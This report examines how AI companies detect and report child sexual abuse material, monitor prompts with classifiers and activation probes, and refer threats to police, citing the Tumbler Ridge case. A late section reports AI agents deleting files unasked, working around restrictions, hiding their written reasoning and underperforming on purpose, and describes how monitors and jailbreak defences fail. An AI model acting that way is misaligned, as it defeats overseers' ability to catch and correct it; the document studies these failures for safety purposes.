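| Using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
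| Trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Too little information to tell | 200,000+ |

NCMEC cannot say what half of these reports were about. The great majority of the rest involve a file that someone uploaded or altered. Companies may have found many of those files by ordinary matching, which would mean that the old method still accounts for much of the detection on AI services. Fewer than 2% of the reports clearly concern people who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM.

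AI-related reports grew, but by less than the first totals suggested. NCMEC counted 67,000 in 2024. If Amazon also marked its reports as AI-related that year, other companies and the public sent about 36,000, and the total without Amazon rose roughly elevenfold in a year. Pfefferkorn had concluded in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume", partly because McNulty had said other companies sent AI-related reports in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's own later count is too high to fit that description, so McNulty may have meant only reports about training data.

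Companies also fail to label many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025 NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000. The label matters to police, who need to know whether there is a child to look for. Some developers have their models mark images as they generate them. Amazon's own image models, for example, embed an invisible watermark in every picture, but this helps only if the offender used such a model and the watermark survives.

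### Testing a model without making the images

The most direct way to test whether a model can produce CSAM is to prompt it to do so. In the United States, a tester who succeeds commits a crime, whatever their motive, and the UK government cited the same problem as its reason for changing its law. Developers therefore use substitutes for this test or, as Kale and colleagues report, avoid it altogether.

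One substitute is to test whether a model can depict each concept separately. Thorn suggests treating any model that can depict both children and nude adults as able to combine the two. Kale and colleagues tested the idea with harmless concepts. They trained image generators on pictures of blond people and pictures of people wearing glasses, with no picture showing both. Given enough examples of each, the models could produce blond people in glasses. In Cretu and colleagues' experiment, models could still produce children wearing glasses after filters had removed 94% of the pictures of children.

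These results show that cleaning training data has limits. Removing CSAM stops a developer from copying and using images of a victim's abuse, which is reason enough to do it. But removing 4,376 files from billions probably made little difference to what Amazon's models could generate.

A second substitute examines the model's internal activity without producing a picture. Mai and colleagues describe a method for checking add-ons, small files that adapt an image generator to a particular subject. The tester runs random noise through the model with the add-on attached and records the activity inside it. A classifier then tests whether that activity resembles the activity produced by add-ons known to be specialised for CSAM. A hosting site could screen uploads this way without exposing anyone to an image. The method needs further work on other kinds of model and on deliberate evasion.

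Testers can also try lawful requests that come close to the forbidden ones. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns against reading the results as a score. Finding 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a much higher failure rate than finding 500 in 10 million, and a company may find more failures because its testers have improved. If such a test produces CSAM by accident, the company has to report it. The coalition has written a standard template for these reports so that police can see there is no ordinary suspect or victim.

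Mai and colleagues write that results on a substitute might not carry over to real material, because the model may represent the forbidden content differently and because offenders may adapt models in ways that the substitute doesn't reproduce. They propose that organisations with legal permission repeat the tests on real material, which would show everyone else which substitutes to trust.

### Authorised testing in the UK and the US

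The UK's scheme for authorised testing could provide this permission once it is operating. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government give approved testers a defence against prosecution. In 2025 the government named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and promised that a group of experts would design safeguards against leaks and harm to staff. The minister Hanson wrote in a letter that the defence replaced a narrower clause and also covers tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming.

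The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence did not come into force when the act became law. The UK government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models to create such images and will not criminalise ordinary AI developers.

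US federal law has no equivalent permission. Arkansas law protects adversarial testing, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* recommends that other states create a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work. But a state can't protect a tester from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that a short, narrow federal law would help most. The Justice Department could also publish a promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw that promise.

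One objection is that offenders would pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and contractors. She has also met an objection in Congress that safer testing would be a favour to big technology companies that deserve punishment. A bipartisan Senate bill would protect companies that in good faith follow guidelines for removing CSAM from training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. However, cleaning data is different from testing a finished model.

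Developers may face legal risk even if they do no testing. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that under German law the person responsible for a model can be liable for assisting a user who generates CSAM with it. This requires at least conditional intent, which roughly means accepting that the crime may happen. The quality of the developer's content moderation can affect the outcome, and a developer who can't test its safeguards will find it harder to judge how well they work.

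### Proposals for models that no provider can watch

Kale and colleagues argue that ordinary AI safety methods depend on data and tests that child protection doesn't allow. They want hotlines and police to give developers limited, secure access to CSAM, companies to share the prompts that offenders use, and lawmakers to let vetted institutions evaluate models. They also want developers to disclose whether they filtered their training data. They acknowledge the opposing view that existing methods would be enough if companies applied them consistently. Amazon's case partly supports that view, since human review before reporting would have prevented most of the damage. That view is less convincing for models that anyone can download.

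Most AI-generated abuse material comes from such open models, according to Kale and colleagues. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so the developer has to act before release. Some researchers are trying to build models that lose their abilities when someone retrains them for a forbidden purpose. But developing this resistance often requires training on the forbidden task, which brings back the legal problem.

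Once a model has been released, it can only be checked at the site that hosts it. Some sites block files on a list of models known to be optimised for CSAM. These lists use cryptographic hashes, so any change to a file defeats the match, as it did with image matching before PhotoDNA. Mai and colleagues call for a fingerprint that would survive changes to a model, but people have easily circumvented the early versions. Compiling a list is also risky, because finding the models can mean visiting criminal sites.

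Under the new laws, a British prosecutor will have to show that someone made or adapted a model to produce CSAM. A general-purpose model may be able to produce it even if nobody intended that. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions so far that could show how much evidence is enough. Investigators might try to prove that a model was trained on known abuse images, but existing tests don't reliably keep false positives low enough for a court. The tests work better on small add-ons trained on few images.

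It is equally unclear whether a model could itself count as an illegal image. Both countries treat data that someone can convert into an image like the image itself. Unlike a compressed file, a model rarely gives back the exact picture that went in. In one experiment that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers recovered only 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated training images.

Researchers who find a weakness in a detector also lack a safe way to report it. In computer security, researchers tell the maker privately and publish after a fix. Mai and colleagues note that no organisation coordinates such reports for AI-generated abuse, and that some services profit from the capability a researcher would report.

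## 2025 to 2026: how AI companies monitor prompts and outputs

OpenAI's published descriptions show how one company checks what users send to its models and what the models write:

1. Software compares uploaded images with fingerprints of known CSAM and runs Thorn's classifier to find new material. Some users upload CSAM and ask the model to describe it, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), so matching is as useful here as on any platform.
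2. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests.
3. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation has to do with cybersecurity or with biological and chemical risks. If it does, a second model trained to apply OpenAI's rules reads the exchange and blocks high-risk answers.
4. In higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's internal activity as it writes. If a harmful answer seems to be coming, the user sees no more text until a separate check has decided.
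5. Accounts that pass certain risk thresholds get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI may then make the model refuse more of the user's requests, withdraw its most advanced abilities, or suspend or ban the account.
6. Investigators look for banned users who come back with new accounts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the most capable model the company had released by September 2026, describes the system in steps 2 to 5. Human review comes late in the process, and even in child safety, OpenAI's experts review a conversation only after a classifier has flagged it.

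Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, so a single account may serve thousands of people. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* therefore asks developers to send a scrambled identifier for each user. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the entire app.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A classifier that reads text is usually a language model itself. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a classifier about as capable as the model it checks can double the provider's computing costs. A probe is a kind of classifier that avoids most of this cost.

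A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing the next one. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. A high score means the text is probably harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the sum is the only extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

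One odd token can produce a high score by chance, so Anthropic's probe uses a running average of recent scores. But averaging over a long text can hide a short harmful passage among pages of harmless text. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, and they got better results by using the highest scores instead of an average. Roblox's Sentinel uses skewness for much the same reason.

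Both companies use the probe to decide which conversations need a check that uses more computing power. Google's design lets prompts with low scores through, flags those with high scores, and has a language model decide the cases in between. In tests, the language model reviewed only about 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who keep adjusting their approach.

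### Refusals and computing costs

Anthropic trained the classifiers in its first system on synthetic examples based on a set of written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The successor refused 0.05% of traffic in a December 2025 trial on real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, an apparent improvement of nearly eightfold, but their comparison of four designs with one another is less favorable.

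| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

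By this measure, the newest design refuses about a third less often than the first, but more often than the two designs before it. The extra computation fell much more. If the first design added the 23.7% measured in 2025, the newest adds less than 1%.

The figures in the last column come from red-teamers who tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as serious if a single method produced detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Red-teamers found only one such weakness in the newest design, in about 198,000 attempts. If that design were no better than the first, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The newest design is probably stronger, but the evidence for this is moderate.

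No one found a method that worked on all eight questions against the newest design. The same was true of the third design during its official test, but experts outside the test later found such methods, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Counting attempts can also make a defence look better than it is. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for a model made by the AI company Reflection AI. They replayed recorded attacks, and the share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 kinds of forbidden behaviour, at least one attack still got through, which is all an attacker who can keep trying needs. The attacking software also got no feedback from the probe, so it couldn't adapt its attacks to evade it.

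Even a probe that takes little computation can slow the model or require extra hardware. Reflection AI's probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but it needed a fifth graphics processor beside the four running the model. When the probe shared one of those four, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### A billion conversations a day

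Suppose a provider handles 1 billion conversations a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its first check flags 95% of the dangerous conversations and 0.1% of the innocent ones, which is 950 correct flags and about a million wrong ones. A second, more careful check keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones, leaving about 900 dangerous conversations and 10,000 innocent ones flagged.

If a person then spends five minutes on each conversation, the review takes about 900 hours a day. With six hours of reading in a shift, the provider needs about 150 reviewers every day. About 8% of the conversations they read are dangerous, and the two checks have already missed nearly 100 other dangerous ones.

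The result depends heavily on the 1%. Suppose the second check also has a false-positive rate of 0.1% when tested alone on ordinary traffic. If the two checks' errors were independent, the second would keep only 0.1% of the first's wrong flags.

| Share of wrong flags the second check keeps | Innocent conversations left | Share of remaining flags that are right | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
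| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1,000 | 47% | 26 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8% | 150 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.9% | 1,400 |

In practice the errors aren't independent. The second check runs only on a million conversations that the first classifier has already flagged, and it will often flag a harmless one, such as a toxicologist's question about nerve agents, for the same reason the first did. The 1% figure is at least realistic. In Anthropic's trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

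The checks also tend to miss the same requests, especially if developers trained them on the same examples. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers scored red-team attacks, two text classifiers agreed more with each other than a probe did with a text classifier. Pairing a probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two text classifiers. A second check that works differently is therefore more useful than one that is only larger. OpenAI trains its model to refuse biological misuse separately from training its classifiers, so that their errors overlap less.

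Human reviewers are a third check with a similar limitation. They have a better sense of why people ask odd questions, but they read the same words as a classifier and usually can't tell whether a user who claims to be a toxicologist is one.

### No list of known requests

Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that historically only several hundred thousand CSAM images were in circulation, few enough for a shared list to work. Technology companies share a similar list for terrorist content, which in early 2024 covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. AI providers can check uploads against the CSAM lists, and NCMEC now also offers a list for AI-generated CSAM.

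No such list exists for requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, because users can word the same request in countless ways. The closest equivalent is a collection of known jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to give help it should refuse. OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks that testers have found and tries them on each new model. It found no significant regressions in GPT-6 Astra.

A collection of known jailbreaks goes out of date faster than a list of abuse images. A confirmed abuse image stays illegal, so even the thousandth match may lead police to an offender. But a jailbreak loses most of its value as a warning sign once the company has fixed the weakness and attackers have moved on. Test scores on old attacks can therefore be misleading. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison favours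 Astra because OpenAI had its attack software write the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which only partly corrects for this.

AI companies can legally produce examples of most of what they are looking for, whereas Thorn's engineers can't look at the images their classifier gets wrong. Alfano and colleagues had an AI system attack their model in simulated computer environments, and combined the results with real and purchased conversations to get more than a million labelled passages. Their probe was still improving when they ran out of data.

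The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test, while a general-purpose language model detected 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues had set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set. But a language model had labelled the passages, and Alfano and colleagues left out those it did not label because its reasoning could lead to either verdict. This is like testing a CSAM classifier without pictures of people who could be 17 or 22. The probe's recall on doubtful cases, where reviewers most need help, is therefore unknown.

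### The same question from a defender and an attacker

An abuse image is illegal in almost anyone's hands, but much of cybersecurity can be harmless or harmful depending on the purpose. Alfano and colleagues treat fixing a flaw as always harmless and stealing passwords as always harmful, but scanning a network or testing its defences can be either. Kramár and colleagues likewise describe harmful prompts as very similar to common and valuable defensive ones.

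At the same setting, Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions but 5.7% of 750 harmless security questions. The security questions came from a test of wrongful refusals, so they were probably harder than average. Still, people who work in security will be wrongly flagged far more often than other users.

Requiring several flags before reviewing an account removes random mistakes but leaves systematic ones. Suppose the billion daily conversations come from 200 million people, each of whom has 150 a month, and a provider reviews anyone with at least five flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ordinary user has about a one in 1.8 million chance of reaching five, so the provider would review only about 110 innocent people a month. Someone who has ten dangerous conversations will almost certainly reach five. But a security professional whose 150 conversations resemble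 the harmless questions in the test can expect between eight and nine flags, and has a 93% chance of being reviewed. Apple's system would have had a similar problem with bursts of family photos.

OpenAI addresses this by checking who the user is. Security specialists can verify their identity and apply for a setting called Daybreak Blue. Astra completes 92% of test tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a security flaw is real) with this setting, compared with 2.4% without it. OpenAI has in effect decided that it can't judge such a request by its text alone. Biology researchers can apply for a similar programme, but only through their organisations.

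Without such checks, a provider has to accept either answering more requests it should refuse or blocking more harmless ones. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also failed to answer 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Identity checks also have weaknesses. OpenAI's list of threats includes hijacked accounts of trusted users and people who split a harmful project across several accounts, with each step permissible on its own. A provider that sees only one step lacks context, as did the Google reviewer who saw a single photo of a sick child.

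### What a provider can do about a flag

A platform that finds an abuse image can remove it, but the abuse has already happened. An AI provider can stop a harmful answer before the user sees it. It can also answer with a weaker model, make its usual model more cautious for one account, or retrain that model to behave differently for everyone.

These milder responses make low precision more tolerable. If the provider with a billion conversations a day refused 0.05% of them, as in Anthropic's trial, it would refuse 500,000. If only 1,000 conversations were dangerous, at least 99.8% of those refusals would be wrong. Most of the refusals would annoy the user for a minute, whereas reporting the same conversations to the police would be a disaster on the scale of Amazon's. A provider can therefore set a loose threshold for refusing an answer and a much stricter one for closing an account. Amazon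 failed to make this distinction between deleting a file and reporting it.

Refusals are more disruptive when the model is carrying out a long task on its own as an agent, because a false alarm can make the user lose several hours of work rather than just have to rephrase a question. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

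AI companies ban users, as platforms do, and in both cases banned users can return with new accounts. OpenAI bans anyone who tries to upload or generate CSAM, and acknowledges that some of them come back this way. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of the safeguards on an earlier OpenAI product, expresses doubt that bans will be effective against misuse in general. Bans probably work better against people who want convenience than against people who are willing to plan.

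### Attackers who use other models

A provider can't monitor people who use someone else's model. Alfano and colleagues write that models capable of hacking led to a general increase in cyberattacks in October 2026. Monitoring's effect on such attacks depends on which models the attackers use. Someone a provider has refused may run an open model instead, or buy resold access to a monitored one.

When an attacker uses resold access, the prompts still pass through the provider's systems, so checks on each conversation still work. However, a review of the account may lead to the person whose access was resold instead of the attacker. If the attacker runs an open model on their own machine, no provider monitors the prompts or outputs.

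If attackers do turn to open models, they may do so because those models are cheap rather than to avoid monitoring. A refusal by the best model makes little difference to an attack that a weaker model can handle.

Monitoring matters more for abilities that only the most advanced models have. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If no open model can do this, refusing an attacker prevents harm, at least until open models catch up.

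Displacement also makes a provider's own statistics hard to interpret. If flags for cyberattacks fall by half, attackers may have given up, found a way past the classifiers or switched to an open model. Similarly, nobody could say what happened to the missing reports after Facebook encrypted Messenger.

### When the model itself misbehaves

AI companies now also have to monitor the conduct of the model itself, a task with no precedent in child protection. An agent may delete files without being asked, or work around a restriction to finish its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access and, among other changes, began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

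For Astra, OpenAI also monitors customers' agents. The monitor reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. If the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent to avoid slowing it down, so the agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes. Some requests also carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can't connect them into a sequence or stop the conversation.

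Misbehaviour by AI models may be much more common than dangerous behaviour by users. OpenAI simulated 50,319 of its own staff's coding tasks with a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, and its software flagged 42 of them, or about one in 1,200, for fairly serious misbehaviour. In the invented example of a billion conversations, only one in a million was dangerous. The 42 flags are not confirmed cases, but if the true rate is anywhere near one in 1,200, reviewers would waste much less time on false alarms.

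A model's chain of thought may not reveal what the model is doing. OpenAI tests how well models can control their written reasoning by telling them, for example, to think about something unrelated to the question. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Astra also succeeded when OpenAI told it to do badly on a test on purpose without being caught. This shows that Astra can hide its reasoning, but it doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted.

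Deliberate underperformance is hard to catch in a single conversation, because a model that fails a hard task looks much the same whether it tried or not. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hard tasks when they are described one way, but holds back and completes 15% when they are described another way. A company would need roughly 900 independent attempts under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a very good monitor cannot detect it by reading one conversation at a time.

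A provider can test how a task's description affects its model by running the same task thousands of times and changing only the description. A platform can't repeat a user's behavior this way. But a model may behave differently if it treats a task as a possible test. In OpenAI's simulation of staff coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 8.8% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original work, which several models had done.

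Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend) is very unlikely across the behaviour of the company's models, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. These safeguards include monitoring how staff use the models, partly after the fact and partly with classifiers that can block an action.

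METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

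The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. If they are right, the risk will grow as models become more capable unless monitoring and training also improve.

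## 2025 to 2026: when AI companies tell police or one another

An AI company that finds apparent CSAM must report it to the CyberTipline. No comparable federal duty applies when a user seems to be planning a shooting, and the company decides for itself whether to call the police.

### Two sets of rules in one company

OpenAI reports to NCMEC all the CSAM it finds, as well as requests for it. If there is evidence that a child is still being abused, staff investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling. If the user was using another company's app, OpenAI tells the developer and gives it a chance to ban the user. OpenAI bans developers who let a pattern of such activity continue.

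An AI company that reports users' requests for child sexual abuse material is probably doing more than the law requires. Section 2258A requires providers to report apparent violations, but lets them choose whether to report violations that are only planned or imminent. A prompt that the model refused may count only as a planned or imminent violation.

OpenAI sent the CyberTipline 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, 79 times as many. The company attributed the increase to more users, more products that accept image uploads, and more capacity to review reports. Growth in users can't explain most of the increase, because even if the number of users had quadrupled, reports per user would have risen about twentyfold. The rest must come from uploads, better detection and review, or a change in what users do, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

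In June 2026 the US senator Jon Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC for some of the missing detail. He asked for separate counts of reports that came from flagged chatbot conversations and reports about generated images. He also asked which companies were still not reporting after NCMEC had contacted them.

There is far less data on threats of violence. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, gives the only total OpenAI disclosed in its October announcement.

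| | Apparent CSAM | A user's apparent plan for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Does federal law require a report? | Yes | No |
| What triggers it? | Knowledge of apparent CSAM | OpenAI's judgement that the risk is imminent and credible |
| Who receives it? | NCMEC, which passes it to police | Police or another authority |
| Published count | 75,027 in the first half of 2025 | More than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 |

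That is about 415 reports a day in the first column and two a day in the second. The columns cover different periods, and the tasks also differ. A reviewer only has to recognise what an abuse image shows to report it, but referring a violent conversation requires predicting what the writer will do, and the same words may come from a novelist or someone having a terrible night.

The US statute on stored communications also discourages casual referrals, because it generally bars providers from volunteering the contents of customers' messages to the government except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Whether the statute covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled, but OpenAI's test of "imminent and credible" risk closely resembles the emergency exception.

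### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for discussions of gun violence. On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported eleven days later that OpenAI had banned the account without telling the police.

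O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. After the software flagged the account, human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because "we did not identify credible and imminent planning".

The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the company's safety staff disagreed and wanted to alert the police, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Detection and escalation to a person both worked, so if anything failed, it was the rule for what to do next.

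The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who has read large parts of both accounts, asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second one, and had received no answer by late September. If they didn't, the ban had made OpenAI lose track of a person it already considered a risk, but if they did, somebody may have decided against a referral for a second time.

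O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria with help from mental health, behavioural and police experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. She wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June account "if it were discovered today".

O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had started loosening the criteria before the killings. If so, it apparently did not apply the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned, or it would have found this one. Platforms that match images already recheck old material in a similar way, by rescanning stored files when a list of known images grows. OpenAI has promised to reassess its automated thresholds periodically, but O'Leary did not mention reviewing old bans.

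### What Canada has done since

Federal ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team after the attack and threatened regulation. OpenAI agreed to set up a direct line to Canadian police. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

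In September the province sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give it the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). She has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold people accountable for what AI does, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

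In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the security writer Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) counts 38 Tumbler Ridge cases in the same federal court, most of them brought by families. The province alleges that reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders declined. It wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a new school, among other costs. When the province filed, no court had tested any of these allegations, and OpenAI had not answered the substance of any of the cases. OpenAI argues that the cases should be heard in British Columbia.

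The first claim rests on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. No court has yet extended this duty to an AI company. California's courts have also generally limited it to victims the therapist could identify, so even if the province wins, the duty might be narrower than OpenAI's current criteria, which don't require a named target.

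The province also argues that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. If the court accepts that argument, a company could avoid a legal risk by never looking for violent users. Companies that keep looking would have reason to refer every doubtful case, much as they report every sexual image of someone who might be 17.

### What a lower threshold would do

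A referral in June 2025 would have given police eight months to act. That is a strong argument for a lower threshold, but it is based on one account, selected because of what its owner later did. A lower threshold would harm people who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, because companies would refer them to police too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and that ten of the owners will later attack someone.

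| Threshold for telling police | Future attackers referred, of 10 | Other people referred, of 9,990 | Share of referrals that concern a future attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Loose | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

With the loose threshold, police receive reports on four more attackers and on 899 more people who would never have acted, or about 225 such people for each extra attacker. Many people would accept 225 needless police visits to stop one school shooting.

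But that trade-off assumes the police can follow up every referral. Suppose they have time for 200 careful checks a year. With the strict threshold, they can check all 104 people flagged, including four future attackers. With the loose one, they have 1,007 people to choose from, and checking 200 at random would reach only one or two of the eight future attackers. The loose threshold then protects fewer people, for the same reason that the large number of weak CyberTipline reports makes it harder to find a child in danger.

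Police don't have to pick referrals at random, though, because they may know things a company doesn't, such as who has a gun licence, who has threatened a neighbour and which addresses officers have visited before. So a weak referral could be worth having if police can check it against their records in a few minutes, but a burden if a detective has to investigate each one.

The privacy objections would remain even if police could handle every report. A visit from armed officers can go badly, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. People who are frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that might have steered them to help, and that loss would not show up in any statistics. A company with users worldwide also has to decide which police forces to trust, since some governments treat dissent as a threat of violence.

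The company's staff read flagged conversations anyway, so a lower threshold for referrals arguably adds no new surveillance. But it exposes more users to the possibility of a home search or arrest by the police, which is more serious than having the company close their account.

AI companies can also take steps short of calling the police. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI is also giving ChatGPT the ability to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and may pause an account after several of these. Such measures harm an innocent user much less than a police visit would, so a company can apply them on weaker evidence, but they also do less to stop someone determined to cause harm.

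O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would refer the account today is hard to evaluate without knowing how many other accounts the new criteria would flag. OpenAI could test this by having reviewers apply the criteria to every account it banned for violence in 2025, including the Tumbler Ridge account, without telling them which one that was. The change would look like a clear improvement if 50 accounts were flagged, but if the number were 20,000, the old threshold would look more reasonable than it does now.

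### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that it gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria raised the number. OpenAI also didn't disclose which countries received the referrals or how many led to an arrest.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

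He denies guilt. His lawyer says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission could matter a great deal, because a plan that a user volunteers is different from one that develops in response to a chatbot's suggestions. The referral may have prevented a murder, but so far the case shows only that a referral can reach police in another country and lead to an arrest.

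OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't promised to include error rates or referral counts by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that police thought worth pursuing, which OpenAI can publish only if police tell it which ones those were.

### What companies tell one another

A person banned by one company can open an account with another. The same problem in child protection led the Tech Coalition to start Lantern in 2023. An offender may meet a child in a game, then move the conversation to a messaging app, so neither company sees enough to act.

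Companies in Lantern share "signals", which include e-mail addresses and usernames of accounts that broke their child-safety rules, fingerprints of CSAM, web addresses, and terms that offenders use. A signal is meant only as a lead. The company that receives one checks its own service and decides what to do under its own rules.

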